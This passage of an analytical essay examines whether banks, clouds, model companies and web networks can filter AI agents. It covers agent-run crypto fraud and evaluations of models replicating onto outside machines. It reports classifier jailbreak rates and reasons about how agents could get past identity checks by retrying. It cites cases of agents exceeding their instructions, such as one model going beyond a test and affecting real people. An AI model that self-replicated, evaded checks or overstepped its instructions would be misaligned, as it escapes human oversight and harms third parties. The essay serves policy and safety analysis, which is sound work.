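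Any computer can work out whether an Ethereum transaction is valid by checking its signature and the sender's balance. But a bank may decline a card payment because of a fraud score, which it keeps secret so that fraudsters can't learn to beat it. A model company decides whether a request breaks its usage policy, and careful reviewers may disagree. A committee could not order these companies to accept every valid request unless everyone first agreed what "valid" meant. If the definition left no room for judging harm, the companies would have to accept fraudulent requests too.

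Ethereum's validators are also interchangeable, because any of them can add the same payment to the same record. By contrast, only the bank that holds a customer's account can approve a payment from it, and only Anthropic and the clouds it works with can run Claude. Models with downloadable weights are closer to Ethereum, since many hosts can run identical copies. Basic computing power is closer too, but a customer whose data sits with one cloud provider can't easily switch to another to finish the job.

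Omissions are detectable on Ethereum because pending payments are public and thousands of validators can see them. Even so, FOCIL needs a deadline at nine seconds, since computers in different places receive messages at different times. But when a bank declines a card payment, only the customer, the shop and the payment firms know. Customers would not want to publish every purchase or prompt just to prove that a company had refused one.

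The penalty would also be different. Ethereum's software can discard a builder's payload within seconds, but if a card network ignored a duty to serve, a customer would have to complain to a regulator or go to court.

FairFIL's underlying idea, that an operator may refuse but must record the refusal, would transfer more easily. A payment company or web network could give a blocked agent a signed receipt with the time, the company's name and a general reason. The agent's owner would then know where to appeal, which would address one of the complaints in Protect the Stack. An auditor could compare the receipts with the company's records and check whether it blocked rivals' agents more often than its own.

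Receipts that gave precise reasons would help fraudsters adjust their methods, and many countries forbid a bank from telling a customer that it has reported them for suspected money laundering. A receipt also can't make anyone provide a service. Even if Ethereum adopted FOCIL and an agent could be fairly sure that its payment for a server would go through, the cloud company could still return the money and refuse to rent it the server.

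## Whether blocked agents move to unfiltered services

A cloud company's refusal to rent an agent a server does little good if another company will rent it one. Critics of chokepoints expect agents to find such alternatives more easily as they gain access to cryptocurrency, rented computers and models that anyone can download. How much this weakens a filter depends on what the agent needs and whether anyone is in charge of the agent.

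### What changes when an agent holds cryptocurrency

*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) argues that agents with cryptocurrency can cause kinds of harm that agents with ordinary money cannot. The argument starts from four properties of blockchains. Banks and governments normally cannot halt a payment. Nobody can reverse a completed payment or alter a smart contract afterwards. Addresses do not carry names. Contracts pay automatically once their conditions are met, so strangers can deal with each other without needing to trust each other.

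In their main example, an owner tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it sees fit, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. The first new kind of harm, "autonomy", is that nobody can remove the contract, so it may keep attracting victims after someone switches the agent off. The second, "anonymity", is that investigators may not be able to connect the scheme to the agent, or even tell that software wrote it. "Automaticity" means that the agent can recruit helpers by promising a reward through another contract. The helpers know the contract will pay them, but may not know they are working for an AI system.

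The real cases they cite are less sinister. In one, an agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. A bank can often reverse a mistake like that, but a blockchain has no central operator who can.

One objection is that these are familiar cryptocurrency crimes, now committed by AI agents. Marino and Juels reply that agents can operate on a larger scale, make errors, and pursue intermediate goals, such as acquiring money, that their owners never set. These are good reasons to expect more harm, but it is less clear that the harm is of a new kind. Marino and Juels also concede that exchanges, stablecoin controls and the public record of transactions reduce the dangers.

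One proposal is to test agents before release for a tendency to write fraudulent contracts or hide payments. The tests would include agents that have no access to cryptocurrency, because an agent may learn to use it unaided. Other proposed safeguards are spending limits, wallets that require a human signature, reversible transactions, and contracts with a kill switch. Wallet companies and exchanges would watch for harmful activity, and stablecoin platforms could require proof of human approval for unusual payments.

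Most of these safeguards work only if the agent's owner cooperates. A fraudster, for example, won't give an agent a spending limit. Only the monitoring and the platforms' own controls, which work at chokepoints, would affect an agent whose owner wants to cause harm.

### What an agent would need

An agent that operated outside regulated services would need a way to pay, a computer to run on and a model.

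Blockchains provide part of what a blocked agent needs to move to unfiltered services. Gong (2026) explains in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that an agent cannot simply become a customer in regulated finance. Someone has to open an account, pass identity and money-laundering checks, and settle who is liable. A blockchain address requires none of this, but it is only useful if the agent has income and can find sellers who accept its tokens.

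To run, the agent would need a host that rents out machines without checking customers' identities and keeps the machines running despite complaints. A simple script can run almost anywhere, but a capable model needs specialised processors, which fewer companies rent out. The agent would also need a copy of itself elsewhere in case the host closed its account.

The model is the easiest part to obtain, because anyone can download an open model and run it without an account at a model company. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that gap persists, a model company's filter keeps a given ability from determined users for less than a year.

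An owner with suitable hardware at home does not need a cloud service and may need to pay for very little. An agent with no owner needs all three things at once, and losing any one would stop it.

### Identity checks in tests of replication

Black and colleagues tested parts of this by asking whether a model could copy itself to new computers and keep running without human help. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the two fields, describes the results. Models succeeded at many separate tasks, such as starting a server with a cloud provider, but could not complete the whole sequence. They had particular trouble with identity verification. This supports the case for filtering, because a check designed for human customers also obstructed software.

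Later results from the same tests, which cover skills such as passing know-your-customer checks and buying computing power, are less reassuring. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 of the tasks, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. Models were now better at obtaining money and computers than at copying themselves onto those computers and keeping access, so identity checks no longer looked like the main obstacle.

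However, the tasks were simplified, and the published average does not show how often models passed the identity checks. The institute thought replication was unlikely to succeed in real conditions and had no evidence of models attempting it spontaneously. That judgement is a year old and predates every model released in 2026.

An agent that succeeds at 60 per cent of single tasks is also less likely than that to complete a sequence. If it had to pass four independent steps, with a 60 per cent chance at each, about one attempt in eight would succeed. But ten attempts would give it a 75 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A check that sometimes fails is therefore weak protection unless the service also limits repeated attempts.

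Allen and colleagues still describe replication onto outside infrastructure as "out of reach", but *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) had already shown open-weight models completing the whole process in tests, copying themselves onto poorly defended machines. The models had not bought those machines, so an identity check at the point of sale would have made no difference. Such checks can stop an agent from buying computing services, but stopping one that breaks into machines requires ordinary computer security.

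### How much agents spend on blockchains

Agents' use of blockchain payments appears to have grown quickly. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports figures from the tracing company Chainalysis for x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase developed. In mid-2025 Base had seen only about 1,500 such payments in total, but by the third quarter of 2026 the running total had passed 138 million. The median time between a new wallet's first deposit and its first payment has fallen from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes. About 90 per cent of the active wallets that Chainalysis examined received more money within 30 days, which suggests that developers are funding continuing work.

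These developers seem to be avoiding card fees rather than a filter. More than 87 per cent of the payments were for less than 10 cents, and a card fee can exceed the price of a purchase that small. The growth shows that a working alternative to cards exists, but none of these figures measures whether blocked agents move from one service to another.

The number of payments is also a poor guide to how many agents are buying things. A company called a facilitator usually submits an x402 payment to the blockchain and covers the network fee, so anyone can generate millions of payments at almost no cost to themselves. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, examined 136.7 million payments on Base between September 2025 and June 2026, worth $44.1 million in total. They traced who had funded each wallet and where the money went afterwards:

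- In 21 per cent of payments, a wallet paid itself or the money circulated within a closed group.
- In another 64 per cent, payer and recipient belonged to one linked group. Some of these may be a legitimate platform's internal transfers, but they aren't purchases from an outside seller.
- The remaining 15 per cent went to recipients with no visible link to the payer.

Ling and colleagues could trace only $187,861 to a service they could name. At most $20.3 million was genuine, because the closed loops accounted for the rest. The true figure could be anywhere between the two.

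*Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for TRM Labs, reaches a similarly low estimate by another method. Hodge counted $52.7 million in x402 payments on three blockchains since May 2025 and removed those that did not look like commerce, which left $25.6 million. Between 0.6 and 7.5 per cent of that appeared to come from AI agents, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million over some sixteen months. Hodge assumes that an agent's payments vary in size, so the method would misclassify an agent that keeps buying one fixed-price service as an ordinary script.

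Visa's estimates are also modest, and they don't try to separate agents from other software. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* (2026) gives an adjusted total of about $15.0 million since May 2025. The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M* reports another estimate, in which about 4,000 wallets made roughly 90 per cent of the adjusted spending.

Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) reports a much larger figure, which counts every payment of the same technical type on five blockchains in August. But 88 per cent of the money went through one contract that moves stablecoins between blockchains and has nothing to do with agents. Bitquery also found that the median seller on Base earned $2.50 that month. An agent supporting itself on that income could not come close to renting a machine able to run a capable model.

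### Chokepoints in the alternative

An agent that switches from cards to x402 still depends on intermediaries. Hodge found that 99.6 per cent of the money paid through x402 was in USDC, a stablecoin whose issuer, Circle, can freeze tokens at any address. Tether can do the same with USDT, the other major stablecoin. Decentralised stablecoins exist, but nearly every seller in the catalogue Hodge examined asks for USDC, so an agent could not switch to another token unless sellers did too.

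Facilitators are also concentrated. According to Bitquery, 20 wallets relayed nine in ten of the Base payments it counted, and a single source had funded all 20. Bitquery could not identify the owner. If this facilitator began to filter, many payments would fail at first. But Ling and colleagues list 30 facilitators, and Zhang and colleagues describe systems in which agents submit their own transactions, so a facilitator is much easier to replace than the issuer.

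Circle can use this power only if it learns in time that an address is harmful, which is difficult when software makes the payments. Hodge points out that agents' payments are too small to trigger most value-based alerts, and so numerous that they exceed the thresholds of most volume-based ones. Few owners register their agents' addresses, and no person reviews a payment before it goes through.

Denton's reply to the cryptocurrency objection relied on the need for ordinary money, which constrains some agents more than others. A fraudster who wants to buy a house must eventually convert the proceeds, usually through a company that checks its customers. But an agent whose only goal is to keep running can spend stablecoins directly on computing power, data and software tools, which Chainalysis found agents buying. The seller may still have to convert the stablecoins to pay an electricity bill,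 but by then the agent will already have what it bought.

### Which agents a filter reaches

Ordinary users' agents pose the least danger and are the easiest to block. A class ban on mainstream services works almost perfectly against them because they work through accounts in their owners' names, and their owners want to use particular banks and shops. If Citi turns an agent away, the customer can't move a mortgage or a salary to a blockchain, and will probably do the task by hand. Most people have no real alternative to mainstream services for their errands, although a developer whose agent buys data for a fraction of a cent does.

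Criminals have more reason than other users to move to unfiltered services, and less to lose by moving. The sanctions on Tornado Cash seem to have driven away mostly cautious users, and a filter on AI agents could likewise leave unfiltered services with fewer users, a larger share of them criminals.

However, criminals can change the services their agents run on more easily than the services their victims use. A phishing agent might run on a downloaded model and a server whose host ignores complaints, but its message must still reach the victim's inbox, and the money must usually leave the victim's bank. The mail provider or bank can intervene whatever model or server the agent uses. Likewise, PyPI could have scanned Claude's malicious package without knowing anything about the uploader. This protection fails when the victims already hold cryptocurrency, as in Marino and Juels's pyramid scheme,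 because they can send money to the contract without going through a bank.

Agents with no one in charge are still mostly a prediction. A developer or tester was running the agents in all the 2026 incidents described earlier. Allen and colleagues use the term "unstoppable autonomous agents" for systems that nobody can shut down, either because someone designed them that way or because they escaped. They point out that American financial regulation applies mainly to businesses that exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money. They also note that it is unclear whom the law could punish if no human directs an agent's payments.

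Identity checks are a greater obstacle to these agents than to criminals, who have legal identities of their own. Checking identity when an agent rents a computer is probably more useful than checking when it makes a payment, since the agent needs a machine to run but may never need a bank. Checks at rental would also burden ordinary users less than a class ban, because most cloud customers already give their billing details and their agents could carry on working. The burden would fall mainly on people with good reasons to rent a server anonymously, such as dissidents.

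## Whether an intermediary can tell a harmful agent action from a harmless one

An identity check shows a cloud company who is renting a server, but not what the server is for. Sanctions filters did not have to consider purpose, because OFAC had already made the hard decision about whom to block. An Ethereum relay compared the addresses in a payment with OFAC's list, and any two relays with the same copy of the list would get the same result.

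Banks and model companies can check some actions against lists, such as those of stolen card numbers, known malware and addresses that have received stolen money. When the lists don't cover an action, the company has to judge its purpose, which may depend on facts the company cannot see. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) gives the example of a company that approves the renewal of a contract with a named supplier. If its agent finds a cheaper quote and pays a different seller, the agent has exceeded its authority, even though the seller is genuine and the price is within the card's limit. The purchase looks like any other to the bank that issued the card.

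Agents also make some old warning signs less useful. A login from a data centre at three in the morning, followed by twenty quick payments, used to suggest a stolen password, but a harmless agent may behave the same way.

### The evidence at each service

| Service | Possible evidence of harm | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model API | the user's instructions, earlier steps, the commands the model writes | proof that the user's stated purpose is true, and any work done with other models |
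| Cloud | victims' complaints, outgoing traffic that resembles an attack | the reason for renting the server |
| Web delivery network | the speed and pattern of requests, known attack techniques | the user's instructions, and what happens to a page after the visitor has copied it |
| Card issuer | the customer's past spending, fraud reports about the same merchant | the items bought, and what the customer told the agent |
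| Stablecoin issuer | links to addresses involved in thefts | what the payment is for, and often who is paying |

These services also differ in how much they learn from their mistakes. Cardholders dispute payments they don't recognise, which regularly gives a bank confirmed cases of fraud to test its filter on. The bank learns less about its false alarms, because many customers use another card when a payment fails.

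The operator of a web delivery network hears even less about visitors it wrongly turned away. They go to another site, and the first site's owner may never know. PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Agents From Ad-Supported Pages* (2026) reports that only 23 per cent of merchants can see the traffic that AI tools bring them and the resulting sales. The rest would have trouble noticing if a filter cost them some of those sales.

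### Why most of a good filter's blocks can be wrong

Suppose agents make one million payments, of which 100 are harmful, and a filter blocks 95 per cent of the harmful payments and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. It would block 95 harmful payments and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 per cent of the payments it blocked would be harmful.

A better filter helps, but the false-alarm rate has to be extremely low before most blocks are right:

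| Harmless payments wrongly flagged | Harmful payments stopped | Harmless payments stopped | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 95 | about 100 | 49% |

The figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on what share of agents' payments are harmful, which nobody knows. If one payment in a hundred were harmful, about half the payments flagged by the filter with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would be harmful. A bank can therefore make the same filter's flags more reliable by applying it only where fraud is common, such as large transfers to new recipients, and not to routine purchases.

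A filter may be worth having even if most of the payments it refuses are harmless. The 1 per cent filter refuses about 105 harmless payments for each harmful one. If a harmful payment costs its victim $2,000 and a mistaken refusal costs someone $5 worth of time, the filter prevents $190,000 of losses at a cost of about $50,000. It would make little sense for payments of a few cents, which account for most agent purchases through x402.

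However, the bank doesn't weigh these harms equally. It may have to reimburse a victim of fraud, while a mistaken refusal mostly inconveniences the customer. A bank that only wants to limit its own losses will therefore block more than its customers would choose, even if it isn't trying to shut out competitors.

False alarms and missed harmful actions both cause more trouble with agents, because agents act so often. An errand involving 50 small payments has about a 40 per cent chance of being interrupted at least once if the false-alarm rate is 1 per cent. A harmful agent can also try again. If each attempt has an independent 5 per cent chance of getting through, 14 attempts give it a better than even chance of succeeding. In practice a filter will often refuse the same trick every time, but an agent can vary its approach. A service that suspends an account after several refusals is much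 harder to get past than one that judges each request separately.

### What review, delay and caps change

An operator can review flagged actions instead of refusing them outright. In the example, the filter flags 10,094 payments, which would take one person about 840 hours to review at five minutes each. If reviewers cleared 95 per cent of the harmless payments and confirmed 90 per cent of the harmful ones, about 500 harmless and 85 harmful payments would remain blocked. The share of blocked payments that were harmful would rise from under 1 per cent to about 15 per cent, but ten more harmful payments would get through.

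Reviewers may do worse than this when nearly every alarm is false. The people who checked Anthropic's training tasks, for example, dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms.

It is easier to ask the agent's owner, who knows what the agent was supposed to do. Businesses already do something similar for payments in general. PYMNTS reports that 57 per cent of the chief financial officers it surveyed require two approvals or a confirming call for outgoing payments. In a separate study, 61 per cent of firms reserved real-time identity checks for large or risky payments. Asking the owner would catch the agent that switched suppliers. It won't stop an owner who is committing the fraud, and people who receive too many requests may approve them without reading them.

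A delay gives the owner time to object without having to answer every request. If the bank held each flagged payment for a day instead of refusing it, the 9,999 mistaken refusals would become late payments, which are usually less harmful. But the delay prevents fraud only if someone discovers the fraud before the delay ends.

A spending cap helps more when the harmful payments are large. If the 100 harmful payments averaged $2,000 and came from 100 different agents, a cap of $100 per agent would reduce the possible loss from $200,000 to $10,000. The cap would have to apply to each agent's total spending, or an agent could split a large payment into small ones. Even then, it would not prevent data theft.

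### Filtering at the model company

The company that runs the model has the most context, so it should make fewer filtering mistakes. Its main difficulty is that attackers and defenders use the same knowledge. A request to find a way into a server may come from the server's owner or from a thief, and both can give the same explanation.

Anthropic deals with this partly by offering one model under two names. According to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. Anthropic can investigate whether an applicant is a real security company before granting access, whereas a classifier has only the conversation and a fraction of a second to assess whether a user's story is true.

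Anthropic has published error rates for earlier classifiers that target questions about chemical, biological and similar weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues wrote down which kinds of request were allowed and forbidden, had a language model generate examples of each, and trained classifiers on them. One classifier checks the user's request and another checks the answer as the model writes it. Of 10,000 artificial attempts to trick the model, 86 per cent succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4 per cent succeeded with them. The classifiers increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

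A later version, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), refused 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic. It screens every exchange with a low-compute check of the model's internal activity and sends only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that uses more compute. The first check can raise many false alarms without inconveniencing anyone, because it doesn't refuse anything itself.

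If the filter in the payment example wrongly blocked 0.05 per cent of harmless payments, it would stop 500 of them along with the 95 harmful ones. About one block in six would be correct, which is far better than 1 per cent.

The average also doesn't show which users are mistakenly refused. Few people ask about dangerous-looking biology. If one request in a thousand were a legitimate question of this kind, and all the mistaken refusals fell on those requests, an overall rate of 0.05 per cent would mean refusing half of them. Vetted access helps these users most, but only if they work for an organisation that can apply. An independent researcher or a student may have equally good reasons but no institution to vouch for them.

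A trustworthy customer's agent can still cause harm. The UK AI Security Institute would pass almost any vetting, yet in its test Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people. Vetting reduces the chance that a user intends harm, but the company still needs a way to notice when the model does something the user didn't want.

### Refusing every agent

An operator that cannot judge individual actions can block agents altogether. In the earlier example, a complete ban would stop all 100 harmful payments, five more than the filter, but it would also stop all 999,900 harmless ones, about 990,000 more than the filter. Customers could still make most of those purchases by hand, but they would lose the time the agent was meant to save.

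Even the five extra successes assume that the operator recognises every agent. The operator can easily refuse an agent that declares itself, but may miss one that imitates a person in an ordinary browser. A class ban can therefore fall hardest on agents that declare themselves and give the others a reason to hide. The ban is easiest to defend where one mistake could do serious harm and a person can easily do the task by hand, as with a bank transfer.

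### JPMorgan's two restrictions

JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, has restricted outside AI agents' access to customer accounts. *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts* (Faridi, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, argued on a 13 October 2026 earnings call that giving these agents unrestricted access would expose customers and the bank to unacceptable risks. The bank's controls apply to services that log in with a customer's own credentials. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* cites an Axios report that some agents had accessed customers' accounts and appeared to exceed their instructions. Reuters could not immediately verify the Axios report.

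PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that JPMorgan went further in November by blocking purchases by agents whose users have given them a card number. Dimon's comments in October concerned account access, but a similar security argument applies to cards. Anyone who obtains a card number can try it at other shops, and the bank cannot tell from the number whether the customer, the agent or a thief is using it. Visa's and Mastercard's token schemes limit this danger by giving each agent a substitute number.

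The restriction covers how agents pay and doesn't ban all shopping agents. Stripe can still get agents' purchases through by issuing a single-use virtual card. This is safer, but merchants complain that the card counts as a commercial card and costs them more to accept.

Other banks have judged the same risk differently. Agents already shop with cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup, although Bank of America and Citigroup restrict agents' access to accounts. This suggests that a bank can tolerate card purchases by agents, at least at today's volumes. But the banks have not published their losses, so JPMorgan may still be right about the danger.

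JPMorgan also has a commercial interest in which payment route agents use. Evident Insights' *How to unchain your agent* describes JPMorgan's partnership with Mirakl, whose software makes shops' catalogues readable to agents. JPMorgan processes the payments and replaces the customer's card number with a one-time token, and the two companies are testing the system with selected retailers. Each purchase made through this system instead of with a bare card number would be safer and more profitable for the bank. EMARKETER's *JPMorgan's AI ambitions hinge on a familiar banking asset* reports that the bank also plans to pilot its own AI travel agent for consumers before the end of the year.

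Account access has commercial value too. Bloomberg Government's *JPMorgan Tells Fintechs to Pay Up for Customer Data Access* reports that in 2025 the bank told financial technology companies they would have to pay for customer data they had typically received free. An agent that logs in as the customer could collect much of the same data without paying. JPMorgan would therefore have had a commercial reason to restrict agents even if they were safe, though this doesn't prove that the security reasons are a pretext.

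### RBC and the other Canadian banks

On 27 October, Royal Bank of Canada (RBC), the country's largest bank, announced that it was blocking third-party personal agents, such as Meta's Muse assistant, from online banking and any other RBC service behind a login. PYMNTS's *RBC Blocks Third-Party Personal AI Agents Over Fraud Risks* (2026) reports that the bank's article for customers cited fraud and consumer harm. RBC's chief executive, Dave McKay, wrote on LinkedIn that "nothing is more important than the security of client information", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Some Canadian banks blocking personal AI agents amid security concerns* (2026).

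Two senior executives gave another reason for the decision in a memo to staff, according to 凤凰网's *加拿大最大银行对AI下封禁令* (2026), a Chinese news article that draws on Bloomberg's reporting. After a full security review, they concluded that agents could create unacceptable risks for clients, including legal liability and actions beyond what the client expected.

Both concerns arise because the bank cannot tell whether a customer asked for a transfer that an agent made using the customer's password. If the customer disputes the transfer, someone has to decide whether giving the agent a password amounted to permission. RBC refuses all third-party agents, so it doesn't have to settle that question for each transfer.

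RBC accepted that the ban might disappoint what it called a small portion of its clients. The number may be small today, but those clients could lose something worthwhile. Forster (2026), in *The promise and perils of using AI agents for banking*, points out that agents could save customers money, though they also give customers and banks reason for caution. Some of those savings might come at a bank's expense, for instance if an agent kept moving deposits to whichever competitor paid the most interest. The ban also covers only third-party agents, so RBC could still offer its own.

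Other banks made the same choice within days. Bank of Montreal (BMO) told the Canadian Press that, to protect clients, it does not let agents enter its digital services or carry out transactions. Lagerquist (2026), in *BMO, CIBC, RBC, TD Bank block personal AI agents*, reports that CIBC and TD also block agents. A Canadian customer who wanted to use an agent would have had few other large banks to choose from, whereas an American shopper whose JPMorgan card failed could use a Citi card.

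### Cloudflare's block on pages with ads

Cloudflare blocks agents by default for a different reason, which has little to do with safety. Since 15 September 2026, websites that join its network have blocked agents on all pages with advertisements unless the owner chooses otherwise. Search Engine Journal reports that Cloudflare also planned to apply this setting to existing free customers who had not changed their own by that date.

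In *Your site, your rules*, Cloudflare's announcement of the policy, Lee and Becker reason that an advertisement on a page shows that the owner wanted a person to see the page. An agent that reads the page for its user deprives the owner of that attention, so Cloudflare blocks it. Cloudflare also blocks crawlers, the programs that collect pages in bulk, when they gather training material for AI models. It allows search crawlers by default because they tend to send visitors back.

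The rule requires no judgement about what an agent is doing. It covers any automated visitor that acts on a person's behalf, usually in real time, and Lee and Becker acknowledge that "often there's a human waiting on the other end". On pages with ads, it treats an agent comparing washing machines for a shopper the same as one gathering personal details for a scam. On pages without ads, the default lets both in, so the rule would be a very poor safety filter. It makes more sense as a way to protect advertising income, and the website's owner can switch it off.

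Cloudflare classifies checkout separately, as "Transact", and the new default does not mention it. An agent might therefore be unable to read a product review on one site but still able to buy the product on another.

The policy also shows how little a delivery network can learn about a crawler's purpose. Google, Apple and Microsoft each use a single crawler to collect pages for both search and AI training. In July, Cloudflare planned to block these crawlers from any site that refused training. By September, it had added a setting that admits them for search but asks them not to use the pages for training. *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Cloudflare puts this request in robots.txt, a file in which a site states its wishes to crawlers. The same setting blocks crawlers that Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI use only for training.

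When one of the three mixed crawlers copies a page, the request looks the same whether the page will end up in a search index, a training set or both, so Cloudflare must trust the company to honour the site's wishes. Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) calls crawlers under this arrangement "Accountable". Microsoft is not due to support the new instruction until early 2027. Websites depend on search traffic, so they are willing to risk a company ignoring their wishes. Rijo reports that 17 per cent of sites on the network block AI training, but fewer than 1 per cent block search.

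Cloudflare's other checks have a similar limit. According to *Cloudflare’s Web Crawler Flare-Up*, its "Verified" label establishes that a bot's operator is authentic and that the bot is what it claims to be and obeys robots.txt. A user could still give a verified agent a harmful task.

Cloudflare has a commercial interest in the default because it sells tools for managing bots. In 2025 it opened a marketplace where websites could charge crawlers for access, and *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it plans to pay publishers when their content shapes an AI answer. AI companies have more reason to negotiate through Cloudflare as more sites block AI traffic. More than a fifth of web domains use its network, and Lee and Becker describe the loss of trusted status there as "a deterrent with teeth". Website owners share this interest, since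 many would like to be paid, but shoppers who rely on agents had no part in choosing the default.

### Amazon and Perplexity

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity shows how difficult it is to keep agents out when they run in a customer's own browser. Amazon sued in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity's Comet browser disguised its Assistant's visits as ordinary visits from Google Chrome, and that Perplexity had released an update within a day to get around a technical block. Amazon didn't need to know whether any single purchase was harmful to object to this, because it wanted the power to exclude the Assistant altogether.

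Amazon says software that shops for customers should identify itself and respect a store's decision about whether to take part. It argued that Perplexity's Assistant put customers' data at risk and made shopping worse for them. Perplexity replied in a post, *Bullying is Not Innovation*, that Amazon mainly wanted to keep showing people ads. Amazon does earn a great deal from sponsored results, which an agent can ignore, and it has its own shopping assistant, Rufus.

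The two arguments are compatible. An agent that conceals its identity makes fraud harder to detect, and an agent that identified itself would have given Amazon an easy way to block it and protect its advertising. The dispute would be easier to resolve if an agent could identify itself without automatically losing access.

The Ninth Circuit's August ruling gives Perplexity the stronger position under anti-hacking law for now, but it did not end Amazon's lawsuit. If Amazon relies on its terms of service instead, it will have to detect agents and decide whether to penalise its paying customers for using them.

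## Whether filters outgrow their first purpose

It is too early to tell whether the limits that banks, Cloudflare and Amazon have placed on AI agents will grow, but older filters on payments and web hosting have had time to. A filter's targets, its grounds for blocking, who makes the decisions, and the layer of infrastructure where it operates can each drift while the others stay the same.

### WikiLeaks

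In late 2010 WikiLeaks, a non-profit that publishes leaked documents, released about 250,000 American diplomatic cables. *Internet Privatization, WikiLeaks, and Free Expression* (Daly, 2014) lists the companies that acted against WikiLeaks soon afterwards, though no court had ordered them to. Bank of America, Mastercard, PayPal and Visa stopped processing donations. Amazon stopped hosting the site, EveryDNS stopped directing visitors to it, and Tableau withdrew software that displayed the cables. Apple removed an app whose developer had no connection to WikiLeaks but gave it a dollar from each sale.

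Most of the companies cited their terms of service, but Mastercard alleged illegal activity, EveryDNS said cyberattacks against WikiLeaks threatened its other customers, and Apple gave no reason. Tableau acknowledged a non-binding request from Senator Joe Lieberman, who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee. PayPal's general counsel denied that the company had acted under government pressure, according to Governance Now's *PayPal releases WikiLeaks funds, restricts account* (2010).

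Losing its host hardly affected WikiLeaks, because copies of the site appeared on other servers, but a blockade on card payments did far more damage. WikiLeaks said the blockade had destroyed 95 per cent of its revenue, and it suspended activities on its website in 2011.

The payment ban also proved hard to end. Crikey quotes Visa Europe telling the European Commission that WikiLeaks' legal position "remains uncertain", and that the suspension would continue unless someone finally determined that WikiLeaks was doing nothing illegal. A ban that began on suspicion would therefore end only with proof of innocence. In a preliminary decision in 2012, the Commission accepted that avoiding criminal liability or harm to their brands probably justified the card companies' refusal.

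Valitor, the card networks' Icelandic partner, had also refused to process payments for the hosting company DataCell because it had agreed to handle WikiLeaks' donations. In April 2013 Iceland's Supreme Court gave Valitor 15 days to resume the payments or face daily penalties of about $6,800, according to American Banker's *Iceland’s Top Court Orders Valitor to Process WikiLeaks Payments*. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, which had collected donations for WikiLeaks since 2012, decided at the end of 2017 that the blockade was over and probably had been for some time.

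The ban spread quickly from one layer of infrastructure to the next but hardly affected other publishers. The New York Times published many of the same cables and kept its bank accounts.

### Operation Choke Point

Some fraudsters take money directly from people's bank accounts, usually with the help of a payment processor and a bank that ignores complaints. Operation Choke Point was a US Justice Department programme against those banks and processors. Department lawyers proposed it in November 2012 and issued 60 subpoenas the next year, according to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *The FDIC's Role in Operation Choke Point* (2015). Saunders (2015) testified to Congress on behalf of several consumer groups that the programme stopped fraud, and asked the department to do more such work.

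The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many banks, had separately published a list of "high risk" merchants in 2011. The list included both Ponzi schemes and lawful trades such as payday lending, pornography and gun sales. The House Oversight Committee's *DOJ’s Operation Choke Point Secretly Pressured Banks to Cut Ties* (2014) concluded that banks had dropped many lawful merchants because officials treated serving them as a "reputational risk".

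According to JD Supra, the Justice Department's own review found no evidence that its lawyers had improperly pressured lawful businesses or compelled banks to drop them, though some of the lawyers viewed payday lending "in a negative light". Banks that had seen both the subpoenas and the list could still have inferred that they should close lawful accounts, without being told to. According to American Banker's *FDIC Still Facing Heat Despite Efforts to Calm Choke Point Waters*, the FDIC's chairman, Martin Gruenberg, admitted that the list had led banks to think they should end relationships, and called this a "failure". The agency withdrew the list.

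Some FDIC officials had gone further in an earlier campaign against refund anticipation loans, which are short-term loans against an expected tax refund. ABA Banking Journal (2016) reports that the inspector general found the agency began pressing banks to drop these legal products around 2008. In 2010 officials in Washington pushed local examiners to give two of the lenders lower ratings, and by 2012 the last three banks had left the business. The campaign shows that a regulator was willing to use its supervisory powers against legal products, but it began years before Choke Point, so it is not an example of a fraud programme growing.

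The Justice Department ended Choke Point in August 2017 but maintained that it had uncovered crimes, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Operation Choke Point Terminated* (2017). In 2022 and 2023, the FDIC applied similar pressure to a different target, sending banks letters that asked them to pause cryptocurrency business. The letters became public after Coinbase sued for them.

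### Adult games

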